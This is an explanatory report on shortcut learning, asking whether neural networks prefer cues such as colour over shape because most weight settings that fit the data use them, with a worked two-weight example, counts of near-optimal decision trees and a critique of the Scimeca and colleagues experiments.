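# Do neural networks prefer the cues that most of their solutions use?

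## Cues, solutions and abundance

A neural network that classifies images uses a large set of numbers, its weights, to turn pixels into a label. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the network gives the right labels on a set of examples. The examples rarely determine how the network should do this. Suppose that every red image in the training set is also a triangle and carries label 1, every green image is a square with label 2, and every blue image is an ellipse with label 3. A network could label this set perfectly by responding only to colour or only to shape. The labels give no reason to favour either cue, yet when researchers train networks repeatedly on data of this kind, the networks tend to rely on the same one, usually colour.

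Colour and shape are *cues* here, properties of the input that are each enough to predict the label. To learn which one a trained network uses, an experimenter needs a *conflict example*, an image on which the cues predict different labels, such as a red square. If the network outputs 1, it used colour, and if it outputs 2, it used shape.

One possible explanation for the repeated outcome is that, of the many weight settings that fit the training data, far more use colour than shape. A procedure that picks one of these settings more or less at random would then usually pick one that uses colour. Most of the direct evidence comes from a single paper, *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* by Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021). A larger literature covers a related question, why trained networks make so few errors on new data, but applying its results to cues requires further argument.

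### Shortcuts

Interest in cues grew out of a series of failures, many of which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. One classifier recognised cows on grassland but not on a beach. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but badly on scans from new ones, because it relied on signs of which hospital a scan came from, such as a metal token visible in the image. Geirhos and colleagues called these cues *shortcuts*, meaning cues that work on the training data but fail where people mean to use the model. Psychologists had already seen the same pattern in animals. In one case, rats that seemed to tell the walls of a maze apart by colour were smelling the paint.

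In a toy example from the same paper, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network to tell stars from moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the images, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but did no better than chance once the objects moved, so it had used location. Shape would have worked too, and so would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All of these rules pass any test on data from the same source, so such a test can't tell them apart. Geirhos and colleagues add in a footnote that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in the image, could not have taken the location shortcut. The network's design therefore affected which of the available cues it used.

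Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on what people want from the model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), describes the task as the cue that matters at deployment, and stresses that humans, not the data, define it. A model that classifies objects by colour suits someone who wants to sort them by colour. It also works for someone who wants to sort them by shape as long as all red objects are triangles, but it will misclassify a red square.

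### Solutions and how to weigh them

A *solution* is a setting of the weights that fits the training data. Let $\theta$ stand for a weight setting and $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ for the loss, a non-negative number that measures how badly the network fits. Scimeca and colleagues define the solution set as

$$\Theta^* = \{\theta : \mathcal{L}(\theta) = 0\}$$

and in practice relax the condition to $\mathcal{L}(\theta) \le \epsilon$ for a small threshold $\epsilon$. Inside this set lie the colour solutions, which label all nine combinations of three colours and three shapes by colour, and the shape solutions, which label all nine by shape. The two groups cannot overlap, since no network gives a red square both label 1 and label 2.

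The training data fix the labels of three combinations of colour and shape and leave six free. With three possible labels for each of the six, $3^6 = 729$ rules fit the training data perfectly. One is pure colour, one is pure shape, and the other 727 are neither, such as "answer 1 for anything red, and otherwise go by shape". Trained networks also learn rules that do not match any single cue. In the experiments of Scimeca and colleagues, one convolutional network relied heavily on colour but also used some scale, shape and orientation, and on photographs of faces none of the labelled cues fully accounted for what the networks did. Researchers therefore have to choose a cut-off for saying that a network "uses colour", and the shares they report depend on that choice.

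The number of weight settings that produce each rule is a separate matter. The *parameter-function map* takes each weight setting to the function the network computes with it, and many settings map to the same function. For example, suppose a unit passes on its input when the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Doubling every weight coming into the unit, including its offset, and halving every weight going out leaves the network's output unchanged. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (Wu, Zhu and E, 2017) uses this symmetry in its analysis of small networks.

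The map is also very uneven. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, summarise a 2019 paper by Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues, who found that the probability of hitting a given function with random weights varies by orders of magnitude and falls roughly exponentially as the function's description gets longer. The tendency to express functions with short descriptions goes by the name of *simplicity bias*. In the form that Scimeca and colleagues quote, it reads

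$$p(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}$$

where $p(f)$ is the probability of function $f$, $\tilde{K}(f)$ is an estimate of its description length, and $a > 0$ and $b$ are constants that do not depend on $f$. This is an upper bound. It means that complicated functions must be rare, and leaves open whether any particular simple function is common.

Weights are real numbers, so we can't count their settings and have to measure volume instead. This requires a *reference distribution*, a probability distribution over weights that determines how much each region counts. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) found regions of nearly constant behaviour whose ordinary geometric volume was infinite, because some weights had no effect, such as those attached to pixels that were never used in a set of digit images. They therefore used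 the distribution that initialises the network before training, which gives every region a finite probability. A uniform distribution over a cube is another option, but it may well give the cues different shares.

With a reference distribution $\mu$ in hand, the *abundance* of cue $k$ is the probability that a random weight setting uses that cue, given that it fits the training data:

$$A_k = \Pr_{\theta \sim \mu}(\theta \in \Theta_k \mid \theta \in \Theta^*) = \frac{\mu(\Theta_k)}{\mu(\Theta^*)}$$

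Here $\Theta_k$ is the set of solutions that use cue $k$. A random setting may be very unlikely to fit the data. This makes abundance hard to measure but not necessarily small, because the definition compares only settings that fit.

*Preference* is the share of training runs that end in $\Theta_k$ when all the cues fit the training data equally well. If 97 runs out of 100 end with a colour network, the preference for colour is 97%. Ordinary data seldom meet the condition of equal fit (most cows stand on grass, but not all). Preference depends on the whole training procedure, including the starting weights, step size and stopping rule. Abundance depends on the network, the data and the reference distribution, but not on training, which makes it informative to compare the two.

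### Three claims

The weakest claim is that preferred cues have more abundant solutions, meaning that ranking cues by preference gives the same order as ranking them by abundance.

The claim that training picks solutions in proportion to their abundance is much stronger than the claim that preference and abundance rank cues in the same order. Suppose colour solutions make up 60% of the solution set, shape solutions 5% and mixtures the rest. Proportional training would produce a colour solution in about 60 out of 100 runs. If training produces one in 97 runs, the rankings still agree, but something other than abundance has greatly increased colour's lead.

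A match between abundance and preference, whether in order or even in numbers, would not establish that abundance produces the preference. Colour is easy to compute because a network can add up one colour channel over the whole image, whereas shape requires comparing pixels in different places. Training might therefore fit the labels by colour within its first few steps, leaving almost no error to push the weights towards shape. The same simplicity could also make colour solutions abundant. Preference and abundance would then rise and fall together because both depend on how simple the cue is. To separate these possibilities, an experiment would have to change a cue's abundance without changing how fast networks learn it, or change the learning speed without changing the abundance.

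Scimeca and colleagues move from the first of these claims to the last within a few sentences. They report that preference and abundance are strongly correlated, attribute the abundance of colour solutions to simplicity bias, and conclude that abundance makes training more likely to end with simple cues. They judged abundance by indirect signs, such as how flat the loss is around a solution, and did not estimate the proportions that the middle claim requires.

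### The volume hypothesis

The *volume hypothesis* is that training finds solutions that generalise well, meaning that they make few errors on new data, mainly because such solutions fill most of the volume of low-loss weight space. Chiang, Ni and colleagues proposed it in 2022 in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. Against the prevailing view, they argued that networks can generalise well without gradient descent, the usual training method, steering them towards good solutions. This was partly because *guess and check*, which draws weights at random until a draw fits the training data, reached comparable test accuracy when training examples were few.

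Wu and colleagues argued in 2017, before the idea had a name, that good minima occupy far more volume than poor ones. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, stressed how much the number of dimensions magnifies the difference. In a space with $n$ dimensions, volume grows with the $n$th power of width, so when $n$ is 1,000, a region 1% wider in every direction has about 21,000 times the volume.

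All of this concerns test error. Chiang's slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, divide models into good ones and bad ones that overfit, and do not mention cues. That division does not separate the colour solution from the shape solution for the red triangles, because both are good and make no mistakes on new images from the same source. The volume hypothesis could be true whether colour solutions outnumber shape solutions a thousand to one or the reverse. It predicts which cue a network will prefer only if we also assume that volume decides between solutions with equal test error.

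Pakman and colleagues consider volume "either tautological or ill-defined" as a foundation, because whether a solution generalises well depends on the test data as well as the training set. They would rather start from simplicity bias. The abundance of a cue avoids part of this objection because it refers to how a network answers on stated conflict examples, whichever answer is considered correct.

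Definitions of the hypothesis also vary. Pakman and colleagues ask how much of the volume with zero training error also has low test error. Scherlis and Belrose consider which low-loss regions training ends in. In their strong version, training samples from the Bayesian posterior, so the probability density of ending at $\theta$ is proportional to $\rho(\theta)\,e^{-L(\theta)}$, where $\rho$ is the density of the reference distribution and $L$ is the loss. Applied to cues, this would make preference roughly equal to abundance. They think the strong version is likely false for real networks and endorse a weaker one, in which the probability that training ends in a given low-loss region is proportional to the reference measure of the neighbourhood around it, but the distribution of outcomes within the region can be arbitrarily uneven.

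### Two meanings of "basin"

Papers on this subject use "basin" for two things. A *low-loss region* is a set of weight settings around a solution at which the loss is below some cut-off. A *basin of attraction* is the set of starting weights from which training ends in a given kind of solution, and most of those starting weights may have a very high loss. The basin of attraction can grow while the low-loss region stays the same, just as a putting green that slopes towards the hole from every side can be enlarged without changing the hole.

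Huang and colleagues explain that a random search is more likely to land in the "attraction basin" of a good minimum, but within a page they switch to measuring the set of nearby points with loss below 0.1, which they chose because its volume is easy to compute. Their project page, *Understanding generalization through visualization*, uses the term "basins of attraction" throughout the same argument. Scherlis and Belrose distinguish attraction basins from these low-loss regions in a footnote, and point out that Huang and colleagues never say how far a "neighbourhood" extends.

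Abundance covers all low-loss regions together, so it cannot be inferred from the size of any one region, its *local volume*. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that individual minima need not be large if there are many of them.

The size of a cue's basin of attraction, by contrast, is almost the same thing as the network's preference for that cue. If training involves no randomness after the start, the probability that the starting weights fall in colour's basin equals the share of runs that end with colour. (With random batches of data, one starting point can lead to different endings, and the share becomes an average.) Wu and colleagues trained two networks from four kinds of random starting weights, six runs each, and inferred that the basins of good minima take up nearly all the volume, because every case ended in a good solution. That is a fair description of where training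 goes, but it cannot also explain why. For an explanation, they had to look at the curvature of the loss around the minima, which is a property of low-loss regions.

The same problem affects the direct evidence about cues. To compare the sizes of the solution sets for different cues, Scimeca and colleagues restarted training at increasing distances from a solution that used a given cue, and recorded how far away training could start and still end with that cue. The distance was greatest for colour. But this measures how readily training reaches a cue's solutions, and the result would be the same if colour solutions were scarce but easy to reach.

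## Examples small enough to count exactly

The weight space of a classifier with only two weights is a plane, so we can calculate a cue's abundance and its basin of attraction separately and check whether they match. We calculated the numbers in the example below for this report, and they don't come from any published source.

### A classifier with two weights

Each input consists of two cues, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and each cue equals +1 or −1. The classifier outputs

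$$\operatorname{sign}(a\,w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$$

Training adjusts the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, while $a$ stays fixed at 3. This makes cue 1 three times as strong as cue 2 at the input, an advantage loosely like the one colour has over shape. In the training data both cues always equal the label, so each predicts it perfectly.

The classifier labels the training data correctly when $a w_1 + w_2 > 0$, which holds on exactly half of the plane. To see which cue it uses, we give it a conflict example with $x_1 = +1$ and $x_2 = -1$. It follows cue 1 if $a w_1 - w_2 > 0$. The cue-1 solutions meet both conditions, which is equivalent to $a w_1 > |w_2|$. The cue-2 solutions satisfy $w_2 > a|w_1|$. These two wedges fill the whole half-plane, so there are no mixed rules like those the coloured shapes allowed.

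For the reference distribution, we draw both weights independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and the same variance. This distribution is the same in every direction, so the probability of a wedge is proportional to its angle. The half-plane of solutions spans 180 degrees, and the cue-1 wedge extends $\arctan(a)$ to either side of the $w_1$ axis. The abundance of cue 1 is therefore

$$A_1 = \frac{2\arctan(a)}{\pi}$$

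With $a = 3$ the wedge spans 143.1 degrees, which gives cue 1 an abundance of 79.5% and leaves 20.5% for cue 2.

### Where training ends

Let $m = a w_1 + w_2$ be the margin, which is positive when the classifier fits the data, and let the loss be the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. The loss depends on the weights only through $m$, so its gradient lies along the direction $(a, 1)$. Gradient descent with very small steps therefore moves the weights in a straight line in the direction $(3, 1)$, wherever they start. Which cue the classifier uses at the end depends on when training stops.

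Suppose it stops as soon as the classifier fits the data. Half of the starting points already fit, and they split 79.5 to 20.5 between the cues. The other half travel to the boundary of the half-plane and meet it at a right angle. Because the starting distribution is symmetric, they are equally likely to arrive on the side where the classifier uses cue 1 and on the side where it uses cue 2. The preference for cue 1 is then

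$$\tfrac{1}{2}(79.5\%) + \tfrac{1}{2}(50\%) \approx 64.8\%$$

If training continues long enough, every run ends up following cue 1. Moving the weights by $s$ times $(3, 1)$ adds $10s$ to the margin and $8s$ to $3w_1 - w_2$, the score that decides the conflict example. That score eventually becomes positive, however negative it was at the start.

The change can come late. A run that starts at $(-1, 2)$ first fits the data at $(-0.7, 2.1)$, using cue 2. It keeps using cue 2 until it reaches $(0.875, 2.625)$, where the loss is only about 0.005. Reaching that point takes about 120 times as long as reaching the first fit, because the gradient shrinks along with the loss. Someone who stopped at 100% training accuracy would therefore report a different cue from someone who let the same run continue past that point.

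This behaviour is a simple case of a general theorem. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied logistic regression on data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. They proved that under gradient descent the direction of the weights converges, very slowly, to the maximum-margin direction, which keeps the nearest training examples as far as possible from the decision boundary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the weights late in training as still growing while their direction slowly rotates. In the two-weight example, the maximum-margin direction is $(3, 1)$.

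Preference and abundance thus rank the cues in the same order, but training doesn't find solutions in proportion to their abundance. Short runs end with cue 1 less often than its abundance would predict, and long runs end with it more often. With $a = 1.1$, for example, cue 1's abundance is 53%, but long runs end with cue 1 every time.

Abundance also depends on the loss threshold. When $a = 3$ and both weights have a standard deviation of 1, counting only settings with a loss of at most 0.01 raises cue 1's abundance from 79.5% to 99.0%. This happens because large weights are rare under a Gaussian and the direction $(3, 1)$ reaches any given margin with the smallest weights. When training stops at the same loss, about 97.5% of runs end with cue 1. A fair comparison of abundance and preference therefore needs the same threshold for both. If we compare the abundance among all correct classifiers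 with the preference after long training, part of the gap comes from the different thresholds.

The factor $a$ may not be a good model of colour's advantage in real networks. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, roughly how readily a network can pick it up. In its theory, a bias towards available features is inevitable for a network with one hidden layer of units that output zero for negative inputs, but not for a linear network. This result concerns features that differ in how well they predict the label, whereas the features in the two-weight example predict it equally well, so even a modest difference in strength can decide the outcome.

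### Changing the reference distribution

Nothing requires the two weights to have the same spread. Suppose we cut the standard deviation of $w_1$ to one ninth of its earlier value and leave $w_2$ alone. We can write $w_1 = u/9$, where $u$ has the same spread as $w_2$, and the classifier becomes

$$\operatorname{sign}\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\,u\,x_1 + w_2x_2\right)$$

The same calculation with $a = 1/3$ instead of 3 gives cue 1 an abundance of only 20.5%. Cue 2 is now the abundant cue, even though the data and the set of classifiers that the weights can express are the same and only the probabilities have changed.

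Long training on $w_1$ and $w_2$ still ends with cue 1 in every run, since the weights still move along $(3, 1)$, so abundance now gets even the ranking of the cues wrong. Stopping at the first fit doesn't correct the ranking, because 54.5% of runs then use cue 1. Starting points that fail to fit usually have a negative $w_2$, and training corrects them mainly by raising $w_1$, which moves most of them into the cue-1 wedge. The disagreement grows with a stricter loss threshold, because cue 1's abundance approaches zero as the threshold does, while its preference stays at 100%.

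The result changes again if training adjusts $u$ instead of $w_1$. The weights $(u, w_2)$ then move in the direction $(1/3, 1)$, and every long training run ends with cue 2, which is again the cue that most solutions use.

| Starting spread | Trained weights | Abundance of cue 1 | Runs using cue 1, stopped at first fit | Runs using cue 1, trained for long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for $w_1$ and $w_2$ | $w_1$, $w_2$ | 79.5% | 64.8% | 100% |
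| $w_1$ cut to one ninth | $w_1$, $w_2$ | 20.5% | 54.5% | 100% |
| $w_1$ cut to one ninth | $u = 9w_1$, $w_2$ | 20.5% | 35.2% | 0% |

The last two rows are the strongest argument against treating abundance as the whole explanation. Both start from the same classifiers with the same probabilities, so each cue has the same abundance in both rows, but their long-run preferences are opposite. The rows differ in how far a training step moves each classifier.

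This doesn't contradict the theorem about maximum margins. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) notes that the limiting direction of gradient descent doesn't depend on the starting point or the step size, as long as the steps stay bounded. But the theorem measures the size of the weights by their Euclidean length. Replacing $w_1$ with $u$ changes how length is measured, and therefore which direction has the maximum margin. In this example, abundance ranks the cues in the same order as long training does if the reference distribution gives equal spread to the weights that training adjusts. Experiments are needed to tell whether anything similar holds for deep networks, where the gradient changes direction during training.

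### Adding one conflict example

With equal spreads and $a = 3$ again, we add one more training example with $x_1 = +1$, $x_2 = -1$ and the label −1, as cue 2 predicts. A classifier that fits all the data must also satisfy $a w_1 - w_2 < 0$, which no cue-1 solution does, so cue 1's abundance drops from 79.5% to zero. Only the cue-2 solutions remain, and they cover about a tenth of the plane. Long training then moves the weights towards the direction $(0, 1)$, which uses cue 2.

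This switch doesn't show that abundance drives preference, because the new example also changes the gradient, pushing $w_1$ down and $w_2$ up.

The drop to zero also depends on requiring a perfect fit. Suppose the training set has 1,000 examples on which the cues agree and one on which they conflict. If we allow one error, every cue-1 solution counts again, and cue 1's abundance goes back to 79.5%.

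### Counting decision trees

Researchers have made exact counts of this kind for sparse decision trees. A decision tree puts a series of yes/no questions to each example, such as whether a defendant has more than three prior offences, and makes a prediction at each end point, or leaf. A sparse tree has few leaves. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, produced the first complete lists of near-optimal trees for real datasets. They gave each tree $t$ a score, where lower is better:

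$$\text{Obj}(t) = \text{share of training examples misclassified} + \lambda H_t$$

Here $H_t$ is the number of leaves and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each leaf. A tree belongs on the list if its score is at most $(1+\epsilon)$ times that of the best tree. Researchers call this list the *Rashomon set*, after the statistician Leo Breiman's name for cases where many different models explain the same data about equally well.

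Checking every possible tree would take far too long. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) quotes a count of about $8.4 \times 10^{18}$ trees for 20 yes/no variables and at most four questions in a row. TreeFARMS, the program by Xin and colleagues, first finds the best tree, whose score fixes the threshold. It then builds trees from the top down and drops a partial tree once its score can no longer fall below the threshold. Suppose the best score is 0.20 and the tolerance is 5%, so the threshold is 0.21. At 0.01 per leaf, a partial tree with four leaves has a penalty of 0.04. If its finished leaves misclassify 18% of the examples, its score will be at least 0.22, however well the unfinished part turns out. The program can therefore discard it and every tree that extends it, and the list remains complete. TreeFARMS tightens this lower bound further by counting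 unavoidable errors, which arise when examples with identical answers to every question have different labels.

Once a question has divided the examples, the two sides become separate problems. TreeFARMS stores the good subtrees for each side, groups them by score and then combines the groups. In a small illustration from Xin and colleagues, the left side has five possible subtrees and the right side has three, which makes 15 trees. These trees have only six combinations of scores. One combination, covering one tree, exceeds the threshold, so the program finds the 14 acceptable trees with six checks. On real data the reduction is much larger, because millions of trees can share a score.

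With a complete list, we can count how many trees use a given variable. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2022) did this in *TimberTrek*, using a visual browser for such lists. One of their examples uses COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, to predict who will reoffend within two years. They found 1,365 trees within 5% of the best score. All of them use the number of prior crimes, and more than half split on it first. About 98% use age, sex or both, and only 33 use neither. On another dataset, which rates cars, about half of the 911 good trees split first on passenger capacity and the rest split first on safety.

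These shares resemble abundance under a reference distribution that weights every listed tree equally. But they don't measure the abundance of equally valid cues. Prior crimes may appear in every good tree simply because they predict reoffending better than the other variables. A tree can also use several variables at once, and a variable can appear in a tree without deciding its answer on conflict examples.

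The training data from the two-weight example would give a cleaner comparison. A two-leaf tree makes no mistakes whether it splits on $x_1$ or $x_2$, and any further split would add a leaf without separating any examples. With a small tolerance, the list therefore contains exactly two trees, and each cue has an abundance of 50%. The factor $a$ has no effect, because a yes/no split on a cue doesn't depend on the cue's strength. So a cue's abundance depends on both the cue and the type of model, and a result for trees doesn't carry over to networks.

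The count depends on the tolerance here too. For COMPAS with the same leaf penalty, the speed and running time that Xin and colleagues report imply about 265,000 trees within 10% of the best score. With half the penalty and a tolerance of 15%, they found about $10^{12}$ trees.

They also tested whether ordinary ways of producing many trees would find the same set. Some fitted trees to random subsets of the data, and another sampled trees from a Bayesian posterior, which favours trees that fit well. On Monk2, a small benchmark dataset, TreeFARMS found about $10^8$ near-optimal trees in 46 seconds. In about the same time, the Bayesian sampler produced 488 distinct trees and the other methods about 20,000, most of them outside the near-optimal set. So we can't assume that the models a training procedure returns are a fair sample of all the good models.

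A single best model is also a poor guide. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, wrote a program that lists trees in order, starting with the best. They ranked variables by how much the trees' scores worsened when they left each one out. The ranking from the best tree agreed closely with the ranking from the best 10,000 trees on only 5 of 29 datasets, while the ranking from the best 100 trees did so on 17.

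Recent programs produce such lists much faster. On a version of COMPAS with 44 yes/no variables, the PRAXIS algorithm by Heile and colleagues took 0.09 seconds, while TreeFARMS took 65. PRAXIS is an approximation, but on the 22 datasets where they could compare it with a complete list, it recovered at least 98% of the trees on average. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) introduced an earlier approximation, RESPLIT, which first finds promising upper parts of trees and then fills in the lower parts. But when Heile and colleagues ran RESPLIT on two large datasets, none of the trees it returned belonged to the near-optimal set. Nobody could have seen this from its output without a better method to compare it with. The same risk applies to neural networks, for which researchers have to estimate abundance by sampling.

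Even a complete list depends on which questions the trees may use. Earlier programs needed yes/no variables, so users had to reduce a number such as age to a few cut-off points. In *ArborEnum*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) published the first method that lists the near-optimal trees exactly while taking advantage of the order of the cut-offs. This makes it practical to allow every cut-off on many datasets. As they added cut-offs, they found trees, and sometimes whole variables, that the coarser lists had missed. Most of the variables appeared early, while the number of trees took longer to settle. Extra cut-offs for age can add trees that use age but none that use only sex, so the share of good trees that use age can rise even though the defendants and their records are the same.

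## Giving a network equally valid cues and measuring both quantities

No program can list all the weight settings of an image classifier, so researchers can compare preference with abundance in such a network only by estimating abundance indirectly. Scimeca and colleagues appear to be the only ones who have tried this for cues. They trained networks on images in which every cue predicted the label perfectly and recorded which cue the networks used. Then they explored the weight space around solutions that used different cues. They describe solutions that use the preferred cues as "far more abundant in the parameter space" in the abstract of the version they presented at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2022.

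They give good evidence that networks prefer certain cues, but much weaker evidence that most solutions use those cues. None of their measurements gives the share of solutions that use each cue, and the most direct one is partly another measure of preference.

### Why the test images need every cue

An earlier experiment shows why the choice of test images matters. In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, Wolnitza and Dellen (2019) drew small black-and-white images with two cues, each made of 27 pixels. One cue was a scatter of dots, which spread evenly in class 1, gathered in the centre in class 2 and gathered in the corner in class 3. The other was three symbols, with one plus sign in class 1, two in class 2 and three in class 3, and the rest crosses. The symbols could appear anywhere, so a network had to recognise and count them to use this cue.

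Over five runs, a small fully connected network trained on images with both cues correctly labelled an average of 96.17% of images that contained only dots and 33.26% of images that contained only symbols. The second figure is about what guessing would give, so the network had evidently learned the dots. But an image with a cue missing is unlike anything in the training set, and that alone can lower accuracy. Wolnitza and Dellen also trained a network on symbols alone. It labelled every symbol image correctly, but only 67.93% once they added dots to the images. So a low score on images with one cue may come partly from the unfamiliar image. Conflict examples avoid this problem because they contain every cue, and only the combination is new.

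### The diagonal training set

Scimeca and colleagues named their method after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists use to test how flexibly people switch from one sorting rule to another. Suppose the images vary in $K$ cues, each with $L$ values numbered from 1 to $L$. The training set contains only images in which all the cues have the same number, and that number is the label. If the two cues are colour and shape, these images lie on the diagonal of a table with colours as rows and shapes as columns, so Scimeca and colleagues call the training set the *diagonal dataset*.

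The test uses the whole table. A network's score for cue $k$ is the share of its answers that match the value of that cue:

$$s_k = \Pr_{v}\left[f(X_v) = v_k\right]$$

Here $f$ is the network, $v$ is a combination of cue values drawn uniformly at random from all $L^K$ combinations, $v_k$ is the value of cue $k$ in $v$, and $X_v$ is an image with the cue values in $v$.

A network that uses only colour scores 100% on colour and exactly $1/L$ on every other cue. With three colours and three shapes, the table has nine cells. The network's answer matches the shape only in the three diagonal cells, where colour and shape agree, so it scores 33.3% on shape. It never gives the shape answer in the six cells where the cues conflict. A network that guessed at random would also score 33.3% on shape, but it would score 33.3% on colour too, so both scores are needed to tell the two networks apart.

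The scores also reflect mixed rules. A network that follows colour in three of the conflict cells and shape in the other three scores 66.7% on both cues. A network that labels the diagonal correctly but gives the third label in every conflict cell scores 33.3% on both. The first network's scores add up to 133.3%, as a pure colour network's do, while the second's add up to 66.7%. The difference, 66.7 percentage points, is the share of all answers that match neither cue.

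Adding cues makes the scores harder to interpret. Four cues with three values each give 81 combinations, and the training set contains only three of them. Each of the other 78 can take any of three labels, so $3^{78}$, or about $10^{37}$, rules fit the training data. Only four of those rules follow a single cue. With four cues and three labels, at least two cues agree on every image, so no single image can distinguish all four cues. The experimenter has to infer which cue a network uses from its answers to many images.

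### Images and networks

For most of their experiments, Scimeca and colleagues used DSprites, a collection of simple shapes on a black background. It contains every combination of 3 shapes, 6 scales, 40 orientations and 1,024 positions. They added four colours, which brought the total to 2,949,120 images, and merged orientations that look identical, such as a square before and after a quarter turn. Because there are only three shapes, they set $L = 3$ and reduced colour, scale and orientation to three classes each. Position varied at random and gave no information about the label.

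They also used UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. Gender has two values in these labels, so $L = 2$, and they split age into two balanced groups. Equal numbers of classes and balanced groups matter because a network can otherwise favour a cue just for helping it predict an unusually common class.

The researchers trained three kinds of network. The feed-forward network has five hidden layers and connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. ResNet20 is a convolutional network with 20 layers. The vision transformer cuts an image into patches and combines information between them. They trained the first two with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, and the transformer with stochastic gradient descent plus a small penalty on large weights. They repeated each experiment ten times from different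 random starting weights.

### Which cues the networks preferred

On the coloured shapes, all three kinds of network scored close to 100% on colour. The feed-forward network and the transformer scored about 33.3% on the other cues, as expected of networks that use only colour. Only ResNet20 showed an order among the other cues, with scale first, then shape, then orientation.

That order depends on a small share of the answers. If a network scores 95% on colour, it gives an answer that doesn't match the colour on only 5% of the images, so its score on any other cue is at most 38.3%. Leaving colour out of the competing cues gave clearer evidence. The networks then mostly used scale, and the order of the remaining cues stayed the same.

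On the faces, all three kinds of network preferred ethnicity to gender and gender to age, although the feed-forward network varied somewhat between runs. No single cue explained their near-perfect performance on the diagonal images. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled cue, but the labelled cues alone could also produce this pattern. A network that gave whichever answer at least two of the three cues supported would label every diagonal image correctly and score 75% on each cue. Average scores can't rule this out, so it would help to see the answers for each of the eight combinations, which could.

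Ten runs also leave much uncertainty about how strong a preference is. If all ten runs end with colour, the chance of a run ending with colour could still be as low as 74% at the usual 95% confidence level, since ten colour runs in a row would then happen about one time in twenty. The paper reports average scores and their spread, not the share of runs that use each cue. An average of 75% on ethnicity could mean that every run used a mixture, or that half the runs used ethnicity alone and half used something unrelated to it.

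Some of the same researchers later trained 100 copies of ResNet-18, a related convolutional network, on each of three diagonal datasets (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*). On each dataset, all 100 networks favoured the same cue: colour on the shapes, ethnicity on UTKFace, and pale skin on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which pale skin and an oval face both predicted the label. The larger number of runs raises the 95% lower limit on the proportion of networks with the preference from 74% to 97%.

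However, these counts don't show which networks used a mix of cues. The 2023 study assigned each network to the cue on which it scored highest, so a network that scored 45% on colour and 40% on scale would count as a colour network. Accuracy on ordinary images, where the cues agree, also varied by dataset. The networks averaged 100% on new images of coloured shapes, 92% on UTKFace and 85.7% on CelebA.

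The same study added a loss term meant to push networks away from their preferred cues. The term rewards disagreement between networks on images from outside the diagonal. In the version that moved the most networks away from colour, 84% still favoured it, while 13% favoured scale, 2% orientation and 1% shape. Scale also came second in the original experiment with ResNet20. But average accuracy on ordinary images fell to 72.9%, so some of these networks may not count as solutions.

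### Finding solutions that training avoids

To compare the solution sets, Scimeca and colleagues needed solutions that use orientation, shape or scale, but ordinary training on the diagonal dataset almost never produces them. So they trained a network on the whole table of combinations, with every image labelled by one cue, such as orientation. A network that learns these labels also fits the diagonal dataset, where all the cues agree. They also used the whole table for colour, so that every cue had the same amount of training data.

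This comparison is fair in one respect, but it uses the networks that gradient descent finds when the labels rule out every other cue, rather than a random sample of each cue's solutions. A random draw might hit orientation solutions that fit only the diagonal dataset by chance, and those could look quite different.

It is also doubtful whether the orientation networks were solutions at all. In a separate experiment, the authors failed to train any network in this family to fit the orientation labels with less than 1% error, even with about 273,000 weights, roughly the size of a standard ResNet20.

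### Retraining from a distance

For their main measurement, the researchers started from a ResNet20 solution that used a particular cue, moved its weights some distance away, and trained it for another 50 epochs, or passes through the training data. They then checked which cue the network used. They defined the size of a cue's basin of attraction as the distance at which the network stopped using that original cue.

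Networks retrained from points around a colour solution returned to colour even when they started far from it. Those retrained from points around a shape, scale or orientation solution gradually switched to colour as the distance grew. Colour had the widest basin, followed by shape, scale and orientation. For the faces, the order was ethnicity, gender and age, although the retrained networks didn't settle on any one cue within 50 epochs.

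The distance moved affects how retraining changes a network that starts near an orientation solution. After a small move, the network still fits the diagonal dataset and its loss is close to zero, so retraining hardly changes the weights and the network keeps using orientation. After a larger move, it no longer fits the dataset, and training has to find a new solution. After a very large move, little of the original solution remains, and retraining is much like ordinary training from an unusual starting point.

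Ordinary training on these images almost always produces a network that relies on colour. Colour was therefore almost certain to have the widest basin, regardless of how many of the solutions use it.

The distances for the other three cues depend less directly on preference, because the network eventually switches from each of them to colour. They partly reflect how far the weights can move before the fit breaks down, which is related to volume. But the order of these distances no longer matches the order of preference, since ResNet20 prefers scale to shape but shape has the wider basin. Recording the loss and the cue in use after each move, before retraining, would have separated the width of the low-loss region from the direction training then takes.

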